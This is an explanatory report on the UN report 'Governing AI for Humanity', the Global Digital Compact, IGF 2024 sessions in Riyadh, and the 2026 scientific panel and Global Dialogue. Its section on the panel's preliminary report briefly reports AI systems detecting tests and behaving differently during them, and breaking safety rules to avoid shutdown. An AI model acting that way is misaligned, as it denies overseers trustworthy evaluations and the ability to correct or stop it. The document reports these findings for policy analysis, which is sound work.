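# The IGF 2024 open forum in Riyadh on the UN report "Governing AI for Humanity"

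## The UN report and the body that wrote it

*Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024, is a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. It makes seven proposals for international cooperation on AI. Three days after its publication, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that included some of the proposals and weaker versions of others. The discussion continued in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Riyadh, where the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office) had slots for open forums.

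### What an open forum can decide

The IGF is a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. The second phase of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Tunis in 2005, asked the Secretary-General to convene it so that governments, companies, engineers and civil society could discuss how to run the internet. The first meeting took place in Athens in 2006, and Riyadh hosted the nineteenth. The IGF adopts no resolutions or binding treaties, according to the Internet Governance Forum's guide to its work (2025), and the main product of each meeting is a set of "messages" that summarise the discussion. It operated under temporary mandates for its first two decades, until the General Assembly made it a permanent UN forum in December 2025 in the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

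Governments and international organisations use open forums at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to present their own work. Under the *IGF 2024 Call for Open Forums*, a session normally ran for 60 minutes and had to leave time for questions. Applications closed on 5 May 2024, four months before the Advisory Body published its report, and the organisers accepted 49 of 73 proposals, according to the *IGF 2024 Open Forum* list. A UN office can use a session to explain a proposal and hear objections, but participants do not vote on it. In this case, the decision has to come from the General Assembly.

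### How the Advisory Body worked

The idea of an advisory body on AI dates from the Secretary-General's 2020 digital roadmap. Member states could nominate people, as could anyone who answered a public call in August 2023. There were more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the Advisory Body's slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The 39 members came from 33 countries, by the count of IISD, a sustainable development research institute. They worked in governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity under two co-chairs, Carme Artigas and James Manyika. Donors paid for the work, and a small secretariat in the Tech Envoy's office supported it. The Envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was also a member, which is relevant to the seventh recommendation, for a new office in the UN Secretariat.

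The members first met online in October 2023 and later in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. Their interim report of December 2023 set out five guiding principles and seven functions that international institutions might perform. It ordered the functions from those that need little authority, such as horizon scanning and building scientific consensus, to those that need a great deal, such as setting norms and holding states and companies to them.

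The final report drew on comments on that interim report. The Advisory Body reported 18 "deep dives" on single topics with more than 500 experts, over 250 written submissions and more than 40 meetings with governments, UN bodies and others; the UN library's entry for *Governing AI for humanity* (2024) gives a total of more than 2,000 participants. The Tech Envoy's office also ran two surveys, one of about 120 experts on opportunities and one of 348 experts in 68 countries on risks. For the risk survey, the office invited people from its own and the members' networks rather than at random, then asked for referrals in regions often missing from such exercises. Even so, half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, and 57% lived in one of those countries.

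"Governing AI for Humanity" describes its final text as a "majority consensus". No member had to endorse every point, and together the members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" instead of "unilateral". The report names no dissenters, so readers cannot tell which of the seven recommendations had opponents inside the group.

### Three gaps

The Advisory Body based its argument on what it called a "global governance deficit". AI systems, their raw materials and their harms all cross borders, while the rules come from a patchwork of clubs, voluntary pledges and specialised agencies. The members divided this deficit into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

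"Governing AI for Humanity" measures representation by counting the countries that had joined each of seven initiatives from outside the UN. These were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 68 countries, including the rest of the 29 states in the Western group, had joined at least one. The remaining 118 had joined none, including 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

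The figure of 118 is more reliable than the figure of seven. The seven countries are the G7, and one of the seven initiatives is a G7 statement, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 also depends on the counting rules. The body's members did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as taking part, and they left out the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A single count also does not show how participation changes over time. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later.

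The coordination gap exists both between these initiatives, which nothing obliges to fit together, and within the UN. The Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments in particular fields, from labour conventions to trade agreements, that may apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, but someone has to work out what they mean for AI. Another 29 documents deal with AI directly, but none is binding. No single agency can take on the whole subject, because each has a narrow mandate and deals with its own set of ministries. UNESCO deals with education and culture ministries, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with telecommunications ministries.

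Implementation is the least precise of the three. The members used it to mean both that governments and companies make commitments without any follow-up and that many countries lack the skills, computing power and money to act on commitments.

### Seven recommendations

The proposals answer these gaps as follows.

1. An independent scientific panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with shorter reports in between.
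2. Governments and other interested parties would hold a policy dialogue at the UN twice a year to compare how they govern AI.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, and identify where new ones are needed.
4. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that offer training, computing power and data.
5. A global fund would help countries that cannot obtain these resources in any other way.
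6. A global AI data framework would set out shared definitions and principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

### What member states accepted three days later

Heads of state adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report was published. That was too little time to negotiate over a document of a hundred pages, so the overlap between the two texts probably comes more from earlier contact. The interim report had been public for nine months, and the Advisory Body had briefed member states in January, March and April.

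The proposals for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue fared best. Member states committed themselves to both and left the terms to later talks, which ended with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Compact had already dropped the proposed frequency of the dialogue. The proposals on money and data came out weaker. Member states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating a fund, and encouraged partnerships and the use of existing UN machinery instead of a new network. The Advisory Body had wanted a framework for AI training data, but member states requested a working group on data governance in general, under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. In its slides, the Advisory Body presented the outcome favourably but conceded that the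 passages on data "need to be worked on".

### The standards exchange

The Advisory Body counted 3 technical standards for AI in 2018 and 117 by June 2024 from four organisations: ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It complained that the standards were inconsistent. Words such as fairness, safety and transparency have no agreed definition, so two systems can both meet a "fairness" standard and have little in common. Some standards are for narrow technical checks while others try to include ethical principles, and engineers and social scientists often interpret the same term differently. There were few agreed standards on AI's energy use. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the members that the inconsistency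 raised their costs.

"Governing AI for Humanity" proposed a modest remedy, in which the UN would act as a clearing house and write no standards of its own. Standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would use it to agree on common language and look for omissions. ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE would jointly lead an AI standards summit every year. The report also left open the possibility of stricter oversight, since formal safety standards could one day give "an eventual agency" a basis for monitoring and verification.

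Member states reduced all this to one sentence in the Compact, calling on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable AI standards. They created no exchange or register and gave the UN no role. The AI paragraphs of the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution cover the panel, the dialogue and capacity building, but not this idea. The practical loss may be smaller than it looks, because standards bodies need no UN mandate to meet or to share a list of definitions. But the exchange would also have included civil society and the scientific panel, which the Compact's general call to collaborate does not do.

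### From AI office to digital office

The seventh recommendation led to an institution that differed somewhat from the one the Advisory Body described. The members wanted a "light, agile" office that reported to the Secretary-General and borrowed staff from UN agencies. They argued that one office could serve the panel, the dialogue, the exchange and the network more cheaply than several separate secretariats, and that it should not belong to any single agency because AI would affect the work of all of them. They wanted the office to spend its first year recruiting the panel, supporting the dialogue, designing the fund with the aim of financing projects within six months, and reporting to member states every quarter.

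In the Compact, member states asked instead for a proposal for an office, built on the Tech Envoy's, that would coordinate digital matters across the UN. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* traces the new body to that request. The General Assembly decided to establish it on 24 December 2024, and on 1 January 2025 the Tech Envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, as its press release, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), announced. On its *Who we are* page, the office lists five functions: advising UN leaders on technology trends, advocating digital cooperation, facilitating policy dialogue, coordinating the UN system and supporting the Compact. AI is one of several subjects there, alongside quantum technologies and data.

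Some critics objected to having such an office at all. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had supported the Advisory Body's members through the process, warned in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that gathering the new processes in one office, probably in New York, would give non-governmental groups fewer ways to participate than the existing, scattered UN forums. The office now also lists locations in Geneva and Valencia, but this does little to improve access. *Digital governance needs the IGF more than it needs a new UN office*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objected to the office's open-ended mandate and its estimated budget of $6–10 million between 2025 and 2026. The comparison with the IGF had some force at the time, because the IGF's secretariat depended on voluntary contributions.

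### Why the Advisory Body proposed no agency

The terms of reference allowed the members to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but they decided against one for two kinds of reasons.

Some of the reasons were political. Monitoring, verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, which did not exist. Member states had shown little interest in "an expensive new organization", and the body's members wanted proposals that could start within a year.

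The members also saw problems with the institutions usually cited as models for governing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rests on a bargain in which states share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and accept safeguards against weapons. The members argued that this works because nuclear technology depends on specific materials, largely under state control, and because nuclear weapons are costly to build and hard to hide. They expected neither to be true of AI weapons. The aviation and shipping agencies can separate civilian from military technology, which is difficult with general-purpose AI. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and equipment for basic research, whereas AI needs a more distributed approach.

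The members left open the possibility of creating an agency later and suggested three developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". Until then, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue would monitor for such developments. But in the same passage the members warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, waiting for a threat to emerge may make any response too late.

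Global Partners Digital did not call for an agency, but its main criticism was about how the members chose institutions. In the interim report, they had promised that "form follows function", meaning that they would first work out which functions AI governance requires and when, and only then choose institutions. The group thought the final report abandoned that order and instead filled gaps in existing arrangements. It wanted the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards in place before efforts to widen access to AI.

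The criticism of the sequence seems right. The members listed functions that an agency might have, from investigating incidents to verifying compliance, but set no timetable for any of them. Their proposed monitoring also has a weak point, because the panel would mainly collate other people's research and states would report incidents to the dialogue voluntarily. A company or government that kept a dangerous system secret could therefore cross one of the thresholds without either body knowing.

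The Advisory Body has the stronger argument on the politics. Governments that cut back even a light package in September 2024 were not going to fund an inspectorate, and Global Partners Digital's own worry about centralisation would apply more strongly to an agency than to a small office. But states' unwillingness does not show that an agency was unnecessary. The members said in a single sentence that the case "has not been made" and that states were unwilling, although some of the organisations they consulted had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth".

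## What was said about the report in Riyadh

The published programme for Riyadh contains no open forum about *Governing AI for Humanity*. The Tech Envoy's office proposed only two open forums, according to the IGF's 2024 list of proposals, and the organisers accepted both. They were #78, a townhall on the Global Digital Compact, and #15, "Digital cooperation: the road ahead". Both were about carrying out the Compact, and they took place back to back in the same room on 17 December 2024.

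The IGF's 2024 captions for #15 begin during the townhall and run to the end of the second session. Nobody in them mentions the Advisory Body's report by name or raises the policy dialogue. Participants discussed the scientific panel, capacity building and data governance as member states had set them out in the Compact. The captions are rough, as the IGF warns. They leave many speakers unnamed and attribute one long answer by Finland's ambassador to the townhall's moderator.

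### The townhall on the Compact

The Tech Envoy's office held the townhall with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, and the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, according to the invitation on an ICANN mailing list (2024). The IGF's 2024 programme page lists the heads of the two organisations, Deemah AlYahya and Maria Fernanda Garza, as speakers and Filippo Pierozzi of the Tech Envoy's office as moderator. The organisers wanted participants to say what they expected from the Compact and what they would contribute, and invited them to endorse it.

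The only comment on the scientific panel came from a representative of a global cybersecurity company that had contributed to the Compact process. The speaker supported the panel, wanted academics involved because technology changes so fast, and thought a clear focus would make it easier to unite people's efforts. Pierozzi thanked the speaker and moved on. Neither of them discussed what member states still had to settle, such as who would choose the panel's members. The member states later settled these questions, and the panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, as IISD (2026) reported.

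A participant from an Indian institution preferred guidelines to regulation in general, worrying that compliance requirements could stifle innovation, especially in developing countries. This is a weak objection to the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, since none of them would have imposed compliance duties on companies, though it is a stronger objection to national laws.

Several participants doubted that governments would deliver what they had agreed. One compared the Compact with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, only 17% of which were on track, and asked how to keep reluctant countries on board. Pierozzi replied that the Compact needed realistic indicators. Another participant said that rich countries had not met their existing aid commitments and that projects in developing countries depended on this money. A third participant, speaking online, asked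 whether anyone had estimated what it would take, financially and otherwise, to include people without an internet connection by 2027.

The last two got no real answer before the session ran out of time. Their concern applied directly to AI, for which the Compact had created no fund.

### Capacity building and money

Open Forum #15 followed at 9:45. The IGF's 2024 schedule describes it as a review of the negotiations and a discussion of implementation, with the results to go to UN institutions and member states. A moderator from the Tech Envoy's office opened it by saying that governments, companies, universities and civil society would do most of the work, and that the UN's role was mainly to bring them together.

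The main guest was Ambassador Eriksson, Finland's ambassador for Global Gateway, the European Union's programme for infrastructure investment abroad. Eriksson said that half of the investment would go to Africa and a quarter each to Asia and Latin America. Eriksson argued that cables and data centres were of little use without people who could run them, and gave the example of an expert whom Finland had found and paid to spend six months in Zambia helping to write the country's AI strategy. The project's Finnish partner had since found a lot of demand for this kind of help.

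The Zambian case can support either side of the argument about a UN capacity network. It shows that a country can get useful help with AI policy without a new UN institution, but the help depended on one donor deciding to offer it. When an online participant asked which other African countries had taken part, Eriksson named none and suggested that anyone interested contact the local EU delegation. A standing network like the one the Advisory Body proposed would at least give governments a known place to ask.

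It would not necessarily pay for the help, though, and speakers raised the problem of money more often than any other. Eriksson said there were many good ideas and the crucial thing was finding financing for them. A cybersecurity specialist from the Netherlands, who worked with one of the IGF's coalitions, had experts ready to help governments buy secure technology but no funds to pay them.

Other speakers described obstacles that money alone would not remove. Kevin Hernandez of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, described a plan to connect every post office to the internet by 2030 and use them to offer government and financial services. In many places, the postal operator first needs the legal authority to do so. A Ugandan participant said their organisation, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, trained members of parliament and others.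 In their experience, countries faced much the same problems even where their circumstances differed.

The Tech Envoy's office offered these people an "implementation map", a voluntary register of who was working on which part of the Compact. The moderator expected more news about it in January 2025 and said it should help organisations find partners. The register would also address several speakers' complaint that they had trouble making their work visible, but it would not help organisations that already have partners and cannot pay their staff.

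### Data governance

The moderator had also asked people to stand for each of the Compact's five objectives they worked on. Many stood for online safety, but the moderator counted only one person for data governance, and later called data governance "perhaps the most ambitious" of the objectives. A poll of one audience is weak evidence about wider interest, but it means few people there could question the UN's plans for data in detail.

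Shamser Mubin Chowdhury, who joined online from Bangladesh, asked how the Compact would protect users' privacy in countries like Bangladesh, whether it would address the power of data monopolies, and how it would help developing countries with cybersecurity.

The moderator answered that the Compact's work on data has two strands, one on using data for development and one on making different countries' rules compatible. The working group that member states had requested would draft principles. The moderator expected the group to have its members by January or February 2025 and then to take a year and a half. On cybersecurity, the moderator pointed to a recently agreed convention and said that countries such as Bangladesh would need to apply it locally.

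The moderator told Chowdhury where to take the question but did not address the part about monopolies or mention AI training data, the subject of the Advisory Body's original proposal.

Eriksson came closer to the issue when the online participant who had asked about Zambia brought up data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data about its own people. The ambassador said the EU was helping to build data centres in Africa, but it also mattered who controlled the data in them, adding that African developers had already produced better financial applications than Europe's and could build more if Africans owned the data. This economic argument supports local ownership but doesn't explain how a country could obtain it from a foreign company that already holds the data.

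### Where AI fits in the UN's older agenda

An official from the Dutch economics ministry asked why the Compact referred to the Sustainable Development Goals but not to the action lines of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN's framework for digital policy since the early 2000s. The moderator did not know, but said a group of UN agencies had since published a table linking the goals to the action lines.

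The moderator called the Compact "icing on the cake". The older agenda of connecting people and teaching them digital skills was unfinished, and the Compact added newer subjects such as AI, data and misinformation. This was reassuring to people who feared that the Compact would displace the summit process, including the IGF. But it left open whether the Compact or the summit process would have priority when both needed the same staff and money.

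### AI governance in other sessions

António Guterres presented the Advisory Body's ideas to a much larger audience in his message to the opening ceremony on 16 December. According to the IGF's 2024 transcript of the ceremony, he described the scientific panel, a global dialogue and AI capacity building as commitments that governments had made in the Compact. Naliaka (2024) reported in *IGF Summit opens with calls for governance and inclusion in digital technology* that he also called for guardrails and a collaborative approach to governing technology.

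Later that day, Japan's communications ministry held Open Forum #26, a review of international work on AI governance. The IGF's 2024 session description lists the Advisory Body alongside the Compact, a UN resolution on AI, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 to agree on rules for advanced AI. The organiser, Yoichi Iida, had chaired the working group for the Hiroshima process. This was the only open forum that set out to review the Advisory Body's work together with other efforts. Japan, a G7 member, was one of the seven countries that had joined every initiative the body counted.

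The Policy Network on AI, a group that grew out of the 2022 IGF and focuses on the concerns of developing countries, held its main session on 17 December. *Main Session*, a summary by the digital policy news service Digital Watch, lists Jimena Viveros, a member of the Advisory Body and head of the company Equilibrium AI, among the speakers. Others included a Rwandan official and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act.

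They discussed the network's new policy brief on liability, interoperability, environmental sustainability and labour. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change wanted liability rules that would hold people accountable at every level of AI deployment, according to the IGF's 2024 report on the session. Of the four topics, the Advisory Body's seven recommendations clearly address only interoperability, through the standards exchange and the policy dialogue. None of the seven would help someone harmed by an AI system establish who has to pay.

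A separate high-level panel gave a small example of the Advisory Body's complaint about standards. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI development highlighted at IGF 2024* (2024) reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, distinguished transparency (how people design and deploy a system) from explainability (the reasons for the system's decisions).

### Who gets to take part

Pierozzi spoke again on 19 December at Open Forum #12. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #12 Ensuring an Inclusive and Rights-Respecting Digital Future* (2024), one of the main themes was how hard it is for outside groups to take part in UN processes, particularly negotiations in New York. Its speaker list includes Dutch and Estonian officials and representatives of Meta, the Internet Society and the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative.

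Global Partners Digital had made the same criticism of the Advisory Body's proposed office three months earlier. The two criticisms are not fully independent, because Global Partners Digital hosts the secretariat of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that helped to organise the session. Still, the range of speakers suggests that more than one organisation shared the concern.

Pierozzi had offered some evidence to the contrary at the townhall two days before. The first draft of the Compact mentioned children's rights once, and the final text mentioned them 12 or 13 times, after a push by outside groups that included work in Geneva. This shows that persistent groups could change the wording, but it is weaker evidence that they could influence a decision that requires governments to give up money or power, such as whether to create a fund.

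### The Riyadh Messages

CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh* counts 57 Riyadh Messages, more than a dozen of them on AI, from a meeting with 307 sessions and over 11,000 participants. The IGF's 2024 *Riyadh Messages* explain that the organisers of each session chose their own main points, which the IGF secretariat used to compile a draft. A message is therefore a point that some organisers wanted to record and the secretariat kept, and it doesn't show how many participants agreed.

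According to IISD's summary, the messages on AI recommend encouraging innovation while managing its risks, and using technology to include more people. The Indian participant at the townhall and the officials from the Tech Envoy's office could all have agreed with that. The disagreements in the two open forums were about who would pay for capacity building and who would control the data, and a call for balance gives governments no guidance on either question.

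## The scientific panel and the policy dialogue

Member states set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, the two bodies at the top of the Advisory Body's list, and each had finished a first round of work by the end of 2026. Both differ somewhat from the Advisory Body's proposals because governments changed the designs between adopting the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and passing a General Assembly resolution in August 2025.

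### The original design

The Advisory Body wanted a panel of unpaid experts from many disciplines, serving in a personal capacity. The panel would produce a yearly survey identifying where scientists agree and where they need more research, a quarterly digest on a field where AI could help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The Advisory Body had two models in mind, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation.

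The policy dialogue would take place twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings in New York and Geneva. One session would focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Participants would discuss the panel's reports, much as climate negotiators draw on the IPCC's. Governments could also volunteer information about AI incidents that their agencies had struggled to handle.

### What governments changed

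Member states adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. They cut the dialogue to one meeting a year and scheduled only two. According to the text quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the meetings would take place alongside ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in New York in 2027. The quarterly digests became "thematic briefs", which the panel issues when it sees a need.

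Member states also limited both bodies to non-military AI, whereas the Advisory Body had suggested that the UN's disarmament office could contribute to the dialogue. It is less clear whether incident reports remain part of the dialogue. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes a statement of purpose that covers international cooperation, best practices and lessons learned but does not mention incidents. A UN news article, *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), still listed them among the dialogue's purposes a month after the vote.

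The hardest arguments were about the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more influence over the nomination of experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for governments to influence the panel. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance.

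Governments were wary of the UN too, because its agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds. They refused to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone and wanted UN staff to do only administrative work. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat. UN officials were rapporteurs for the panel's first report, and three people from the UN University helped to draft and edit it, answering to the panel on content. This was more involvement than the negotiators intended, but 40 experts with jobs elsewhere probably could not have finished so quickly without it.

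Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, and Oweke says they settled for a "vague" resolution out of expediency. The resolution does not specify how the panel should decide its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides matters such as the conflict-of-interest policy.

### What civil society asked for

Two civil society groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Global Partners Digital, had asked for much more detail in their *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*. They argued that AI expertise should extend beyond computer science, and wanted specialists in human rights, democracy, labour rights and environmental justice, as well as representatives of communities that AI systems affect. They proposed a panel of 50 to 100 people, chosen through a public call by an independent committee, with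 published declarations of interests. Companies could pay into a trust fund but would not fund individual members directly. The groups also wanted financial support for members, since unpaid work favours people whose employers can spare them.

They wanted the dialogue to use the IGF's open format instead of the General Assembly's rules, which restrict what non-governmental groups can do. They also wanted participants to identify AI systems that governments should prohibit, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition in public spaces.

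The groups got part of what they wanted. The panel's members include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online. But the panel is smaller than the groups wanted, and governments kept the policy dialogue separate from the IGF.

### The forty members

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 for three years. The search covered 140 countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The member list in the panel's *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) has 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members come from African countries and nine from the G7. This is a much wider spread than in the seven initiatives the Advisory Body counted.

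Still, an expert from Burkina Faso does not speak for its government. The General Assembly's role in appointments gives governments influence over who sits on the panel but not over what its members write. The developing countries' bloc had wanted governments to have somewhat more influence.

Objections to the panel's membership have mostly been about money. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research. Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

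Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise does not cover the subtler pressure an employer or donor can exert, which published declarations of interests would have helped to address. But there is little sign so far that the panel is lenient towards the industry. Four days before Ahmed's article appeared, the panel published a harsh assessment of a security failure at OpenAI.

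### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its members reviewed existing research and did no experiments. They covered seven areas: AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Like the Advisory Body's report, the panel's report does not show which findings some members disputed. This is unfortunate because the panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement.

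The main conclusion is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time it is solid, it may be too late to act. Testing is part of the problem, because developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose what to share with governments. Models may also have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can detect tests and behave differently during them.

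The Scientific Panel was most worried about AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. It also described how concentrated the industry is. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, and private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

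The members thought the benefits of AI depend heavily on how people use it. They cited an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. But the ordinary chatbot users did worse when researchers tested them later, a problem the tutoring system reduced.

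Some of the reasoning is less convincing. Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this contrast as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects work. Institutions may matter, but the US figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, so the gap could partly come from what the researchers measured. The panel's work also shows signs of haste. The summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives the year as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States.

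The members said they do not know whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence on whether any of them work. Governments are supposed to exchange best practices in the policy dialogue, but nobody can yet say with much confidence which practices are best.

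The resolution requires the panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its co-chairs, Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel's text still takes what most readers would call policy positions. It says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems and argues against banning all generative AI for minors.

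### The climate panel and the safety report

The Advisory Body used the IPCC as its model for the Scientific Panel, but the panel's mandate is in some ways closer to that of the International AI Safety Report. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned that report, and Bengio chairs it.

| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
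| Main report | Every year | Every six to seven years | Editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members but do not approve findings | Help to set questions, review drafts and approve summaries | Nominate advisers but do not control content |

The IPCC's procedure is slow, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it afterwards. The Scientific Panel gave up this advantage for speed and independence, so a government that dislikes its findings can say that it never agreed to them.

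The Scientific Panel's work overlaps considerably with *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The safety report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The panel cites the safety report as a source for the evidence dilemma. The panel mostly adds breadth, with chapters on farming, languages, jobs and children, and it has a mandate from every UN member state.

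### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 organisations. The EU's diplomatic service gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*.

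The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's Roberto Viola stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The sessions covered four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

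At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject that member states had excluded from the Dialogue.

The meeting's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, produced a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI has great promise if countries weigh the risks and build capacity; large gaps between countries persist and need sustained investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Few delegations would have objected to any of these points, so they are weak evidence of agreement on anything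 difficult.

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions had urged the co-chairs to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, and to adopt a precautionary approach. Neither request is among the four areas of convergence. The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. Their requests for 2027 included help with visas and two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

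Funding was also unresolved. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress in its statement to the *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The second meeting is set for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The panel's first full report should be ready by then. Member states have not scheduled any meeting after that, although the panel's members will serve until 2029.

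### From evidence to national law

The panel's findings on children advanced further through this process than most of its other findings. Its members cited an estimate that people had turned photographs of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised deepfakes. They also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. The members noted that many AI rules do not explicitly consider children.

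The panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July. Guterres proposed his pledge the same day, and the co-chairs later included the protection of children in their summary. The panel also plans a separate brief on the subject.

After that, the UN can only ask others to act. The co-chairs' summary is not binding, and a pledge binds only those who choose to sign it. A legislature has to pass a law to make it a crime to generate such images or to require companies to test their products for risks to children, and a national authority has to enforce that law.

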